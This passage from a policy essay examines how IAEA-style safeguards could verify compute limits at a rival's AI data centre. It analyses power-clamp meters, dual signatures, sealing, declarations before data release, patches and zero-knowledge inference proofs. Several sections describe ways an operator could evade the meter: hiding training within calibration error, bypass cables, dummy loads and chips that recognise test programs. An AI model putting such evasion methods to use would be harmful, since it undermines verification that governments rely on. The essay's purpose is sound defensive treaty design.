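An error of 2% is about 3.5 × 10²² operations, the daily work of 1,000 of the chips.

| Work at the site | Operations a day | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| All declared work | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | About 6 days |
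| Work hidden within a steady 2% error | 3.5 × 10²² | About 290 days |
| Work hidden in the unused 60% of capacity | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | About 4 days |

An average of 40% could mean that every chip runs all day at 40% of its rated speed, or that 20,000 chips run at full speed while 30,000 stand idle. In the second case, the operator could use the idle chips to train an undeclared model in about four days. A meter accurate to 2% would reveal this immediately, because the site's output would more than double. The 2% error matters mainly for slow, steady cheating, which depends on an undetected calibration fault.

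### Who buys and owns the meter

When the IAEA and Euratom buy a camera together, neither expects the other to have sabotaged it. In a data centre, the host would suspect that a meter supplied by its rival hid a transmitter, and the rival would suspect that a meter supplied by the host read low. The two could order the clamps jointly and test random samples. If they ordered 6,650, each could take apart 200, leaving 6,250 to install. Hiding the work of 1,000 chips would require altering about 2% of the clamps, and a random sample of 200 would include at least one altered clamp about 98% of the time.

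Someone who takes a clamp apart is more likely to find a transmitter than a change inside a microchip, so the design should be as simple as possible. Experience with nuclear safety also supports simple designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Ding of American co-operation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

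The two governments could own the meter jointly, pay half each and have one vote each on changes, much as the IAEA and Euratom do for their shared analysis software. But joint ownership would not protect the rival much, because a hostile host could keep the clamps. The rival should therefore rely on control of its keys and use the ownership terms only to settle who pays.

### Sealing and signing

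Two rivals would be safer if each put its own seal on the housing than if they shared one, because neither would depend on the other's reference images. Opening the housing would require a person from each side.

The host also needs to know what the rival is bringing in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists precautions that hosts take during nuclear inspections. They examine inspectors' equipment when it reaches the country and escort the inspectors throughout their visit. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host put a soft cover over the opened front end of a missile so that inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads, without seeing their technical details. A filter that removed the fastest changes in current might similarly stop a clamp from revealing details of the model's structure.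 Somebody would have to test whether the filtered signal still distinguished training from inference.

The meter would sign its readings at the sensor, much as a safeguards camera does, except that each inspectorate should supply its own signing chip. Every reading would then carry two signatures, and neither side could forge the other's. Some signature methods use random numbers, in which a rigged chip could hide a message. The two sides could avoid this by choosing a method that allows each chip only one valid signature per reading.

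Neither signature would reveal a second power cable that bypassed the clamp. Inspectors would have to trace the cables, and they could compare the clamps' total with the electricity entering the building. At 700 watts each, 1,000 hidden chips would add 0.7 megawatts to a full load of 35 megawatts, and changes in the cooling equipment's demand could easily hide that difference.

### A readable copy for each side

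Each inspectorate needs readings that it can decrypt without asking the other, so the meter would encrypt one copy for each. The host would still worry that the rival's copy contained more than the agreed readings. It could check this without the rival's private key if the meter gave it the random numbers used to encrypt that copy. The host could then encrypt its own copy of the readings with the same random numbers and the rival's public key, and see whether the result was identical to what the meter had sent. The rival could check the host's copy in the same way.

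Deciding how much detail to include is harder. The rival could use daily totals for each server to work out when a company was training, how large the run was and perhaps when it would finish. During a crisis, the totals might reveal a surge of military work. The full record of the current would reveal still more, but without it both inspectorates would have to trust the meter's own software to interpret the signal. That interpretation matters because false alarms at Kimpson's rate would be almost constant at a site of this size.

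A compromise would be to send out the daily totals and lock the full records in a store at the site that opens only with a key from each side. Either inspectorate could ask to open the store if it disputed a total. Daley argues that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets inspectors infer more of what they were never meant to learn, so old records could become more revealing over time. Both inspectorates have good reason to keep raw data from Finland's disposal plant for decades, but a data centre's host would want a date for destroying its records.

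Delaying the totals would also protect some secrets, but a run at the site can reach the declared limit in about six days. If readings arrived a month late, the operator could finish five such runs before anyone saw evidence of the first.

### Declaration before data release

If the clamps read 2% low every day, an operator that saw the readings first could declare those figures and use the unrecorded 2% to train an undeclared model at the limit in about 290 days. If the operator had to declare first, about 25 days of honest declarations would reveal the faulty calibration, because a random daily error of 2% would average out to about 0.4% by then.

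In Europe, this rule depends on Euratom not passing readings to the operator too soon. With a data-centre monitor, the rival would assume that the host inspectorate might do that. The meter should therefore release no readings to either inspectorate until the operator has submitted a fingerprint of its declaration, which fixes the contents without revealing them. Both inspectorates would then receive their readings at the same time, and the operator would have to produce the declaration that matched the fingerprint.

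The rule offers less protection here than at a reprocessing plant, because a data-centre operator can put its own clamp on the same cable and keeps records of every job. The operator still wouldn't know the error of a particular clamp. It also wouldn't know when an alarm would sound if each inspectorate analysed its data with its own program and kept the threshold secret.

### Patches and reference recordings

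The IAEA approves and installs every patch to shared equipment. Two rivals would have no such authority above them, so the meter should accept new software only if both have signed it. Each would build the program from the same source code and check that its build matched the version offered for installation.

Either side could then block a patch indefinitely. If one of them reported a security flaw, the agreement could require the operator to switch off the affected servers until both had approved a fix. This would give the host a reason to approve a fix quickly, but the rival could report false flaws to disrupt the site. Limiting how many servers either side could shut down each year would reduce that risk.

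Changes to the data centre's own software would cause more trouble than changes to the meter's. Kimpson's monitor depends on recordings of permitted work, so a new model or a change in chip software might set off constant alarms until the inspectorates made new recordings. Staff from both inspectorates would have to supervise every recording session, because each one would give the operator another chance to corrupt the recording.

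The inspectorates could test the monitor by running a program on randomly chosen servers, just as they would test a scale with a known weight. They would calculate beforehand how many operations the program needs.

### Repair after failure

If the clamps were as reliable as the IAEA's typical components, 6,250 of them would produce up to about 42 failures a month. Opening a housing would require a person from each inspectorate, so both would need technicians close to the site.

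The operator of a data centre can switch off whatever the inspectors can't see, which isn't possible with a spent-fuel pond. If a clamp failed, its server could stay off until the repair, with both inspectorates' seals on the disconnected cable. If each repair took a week, about ten servers, with 80 of the 50,000 chips, would be off at any time. The operator would lose a little capacity with every failure, so it would have no reason to break the clamps. A failure of the unit that collects all the readings would stop the whole site, so the inspectorates would need at least one spare running beside it.

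### Leaving the arrangement

When the United Kingdom left Euratom, the negotiators deferred the questions of keys and data links to technical staff. Rivals would have to settle these questions before installing any clamps. If one side left, each inspectorate could keep the signed readings it already had and remove its own signing chip once the chip had erased its key. The two would destroy the locked records together and write off the clamps, so that neither held anything the other needed.

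A state can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) cites North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 as a sign that voluntary frameworks are fragile. During a 90-day notice period, the site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at its usual rate, more than fifteen times the declared limit. The meter would therefore have to keep working until the notice period ended.

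Governments may also want the right to suspend monitoring temporarily. Baker notes that START I, the 1991 arms-reduction treaty, let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A similar clause might make the armed forces more willing to accept a meter, but it would let a government switch the meter off just when its rival was most worried.

### Rivals and the right of entry

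European practice contains little protection against an inspectorate that invents a violation, because neither the IAEA nor Euratom has much reason to do so. Both want to reach the same correct finding about a plant, and both look bad if they miss a diversion. A rival government monitoring a data centre might gain from a false accusation. The double signature would help in that case, since the host could reject any record that lacked the signature from its own chip.

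Euratom's inspectors also have a right to enter plants, whereas two rivals would depend on each other's continuing consent for access. Daley recalls that a small difference over access once divided two rivals. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The disagreement was not the only obstacle, but the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

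A meter with 42 failures a month would need far more access than seven visits a year. Negotiators could reduce that access by letting the host's technicians disconnect failed servers under camera surveillance and having the rival's staff repair them all in one monthly visit. The operator would lose more capacity, but the rival would have fewer people at the site.

### Counting work that leaves nothing to weigh

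An inspector who doubts a cylinder's weight at a fuel plant can weigh it again, but nobody can measure a chip's calculation again once it has finished. The operator can repeat a sample of the work only if it has kept the inputs and the model, and the model is what it most wants to protect.

Many critics of nuclear comparisons start from this difference. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that AI is essentially software with general uses, so IAEA-style verification would not work. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) also argues against the comparison, and Hatz cites it on how hard AI is to detect and the large role of private developers. These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could track every copy of a model, but they apply less to a clamp on a power cable, which measures something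 physical.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but that no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome of an AI system in advance. The clamp cannot fill this gap, because two inspectorates could agree on the exact number of operations without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

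The plutonium needed for a weapon stays roughly constant, but the compute needed for a given AI ability tends to fall. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that compute is only one input, because better algorithms and model designs can greatly improve performance on the same chips. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit of 10²⁵, and the 2% error would matter more each time. At a limit of 10²⁴, work hidden within the error would reach the limit in 29 days instead of 290.

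Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI's strategic value rises continuously, with no sharp line like the one between having a bomb and not having one. A run just under the limit would be nearly as useful as one just over it, so the agreement would have to use the limit to trigger inspections, not to measure danger.

The inspectorates would also need to agree on what to count. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes verifying that chips only run permitted models from verifying that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers the second arguably more demanding technically, but it would let some training continue, as the hypothetical agreement does.

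The boundary between training and inference is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and then adjusts its weights according to the results. The attempts are inference, and they can use a large share of the compute. Both inspectorates might accept every reading and still disagree about how much of the job was training. That dispute would be about the wording of the agreement, so more measurement would not settle it the way a laboratory analysis settles whether a cylinder contains uranium.

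### Secret weights and distrusted chip-makers

Leaked weights would give a rival the model itself, with its commercial and military uses, so the hypothetical meter does not touch the data cables. This means it can't be used to determine which model was running.

A cryptographic proof might answer that question without exposing the weights. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its academic and industrial partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model with public weights. The protocol is zero-knowledge, so a checker should learn only whether the claim is true.

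The proof took about 72 times as much chip time as the reply, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving every reply would be impractical, but an inspectorate could demand proofs for one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after the operator had committed to its records. That would add about 7% to 9% to the chip time used for inference. The team does not guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and running code all match, so an inspectorate would need to examine all three itself.

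According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. The company would presumably be among those inspected, which is another reason for independent testing. A FlashProve proof of one reply also doesn't rule out other work on the same chips, but a power meter could help to do so.

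Either side might also distrust the makers of the accelerators. The clamp gives some protection because it doesn't rely on the chip's own reports. But a manufacturer could design a chip to recognise the inspectors' test program and draw a misleading current while running it, which is not possible with a metal test weight. The inspectorates could make this harder by changing the test program each time and keeping it secret until they ran it.

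### What the assumption of a hostile state settles

One reply to these objections is that the IAEA's technical rules have never depended on friendly relations. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary with a state's resources, even at a plant in a friendly country. If signatures and seals can protect evidence from that adversary, they might also protect it at a rival's data centre, even where there is no equivalent of Europe's courts and committees.

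| Ability of the adversary | Version at the data centre | Does the nuclear protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the whole design except the keys | The same | Yes |
| Can make exact copies of damaged housings | The same | Yes, with markings that are hard to reproduce |
| Can detect from electromagnetic emissions when an instrument takes a reading | Runs hidden work between readings | Yes, if the clamps record continuously |
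| Can place shielding or complex radiation sources near a detector | Adds a dummy load that imitates permitted work | Partly, because the disguises are different and few people have tested them |
| Made the items under inspection (not on the IAEA's list) | Designs chips that recognise a test | No |
| Is the inspectorate itself (not on the IAEA's list) | Hides a transmitter in the meter | No |

The reply is strongest for the rules that protect evidence. Signing data at the sensor, sealing the housing and making declarations before the data are released would need only modest changes. The reply fails for the IAEA's other rules, which assign authority. Tolk and Zendel could give the IAEA control over approval, patches and access because the states that accept safeguards also accept the agency as their inspector. They consider an adversary who may try to deceive the IAEA, but their rules do not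 protect the host from the IAEA.

Two rivals would have to hold each of those powers jointly, which would give both sides a veto. Most of the new difficulties in the hypothetical case come from this joint control, including blocked patches, invented flaws and repairs that wait for two technicians. A neutral body could take over the IAEA's role, as in Daley's example of a joint secretariat, but the rivals would first have to agree on its staff. The technical rules are therefore easier to transfer than the institutions, though some of the rules depend on a neutral institution.

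### The wider debate over nuclear models

Baker is more optimistic than the critics in his 2023 study, which he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He examined nuclear nonproliferation agreements, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures.

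Inspectors working under the IAEA's older, weaker agreements missed secret nuclear programmes in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Negotiators had assumed, among other things, that intelligence agencies would find hidden facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a weapon, governments gave the IAEA wider powers. A shared meter would have the same weakness as the older agreements, because it would monitor only declared chips.

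Baker's conclusion covers only training on thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that researchers develop private, secure and affordable ways of checking chips and governments start with a modest system they can expand. He roughly estimated that the inspections themselves would cost about the same as or less than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

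Baker partly acknowledges that the nuclear record is weaker support than it first appears. He knew of no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. This could mean that inspections deter cheating, or that few governments wanted to cheat in that way. The record provides little evidence of how inspectors would handle a determined attempt.

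Baker's first preparation is also incomplete. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy, and that for now a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down. David is not an expert, but the judgement fits the evidence from laboratory tests on single chips.

Other disagreements concern the institution more than the instruments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's institutional form without its means of establishing facts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends the idea against three common criticisms: governments do not agree on the risk, software is intangible, and the IAEA has itself failed. It notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small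 power reactors, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency. Wide membership is good evidence that governments accept the IAEA, but it doesn't answer the objection that software is intangible.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time instead of copying or rejecting the agency's approach as a whole. She thought independent researchers could soon build a public database of open sources on AI, but she rated detailed hardware inventories as low in feasibility because they need a central body with the power to demand them. The shared meter would face the same obstacle, since it can work only after two governments have created inspectorates and given them access.

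Hatz found in her review of 43 works that researchers use the nuclear comparison to find warnings as well as models to copy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Other countries could raise a similar objection to a limit on compute if it suited whichever country already had the best models. The leading country might refuse too, because, as Daley observes, it has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a small lead to become permanent.

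Good evidence may also fail to change what governments do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, supports an IAEA for AI and thinks the comparison between nuclear material and compute is better than many people believe. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (June 2025), he observed that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and that bombs were falling there anyway. Akash Wasil makes a related point in *Lawfare*, where he uses the difficulties of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors in Iran, Syria and Russia to test plans for an AI agency.
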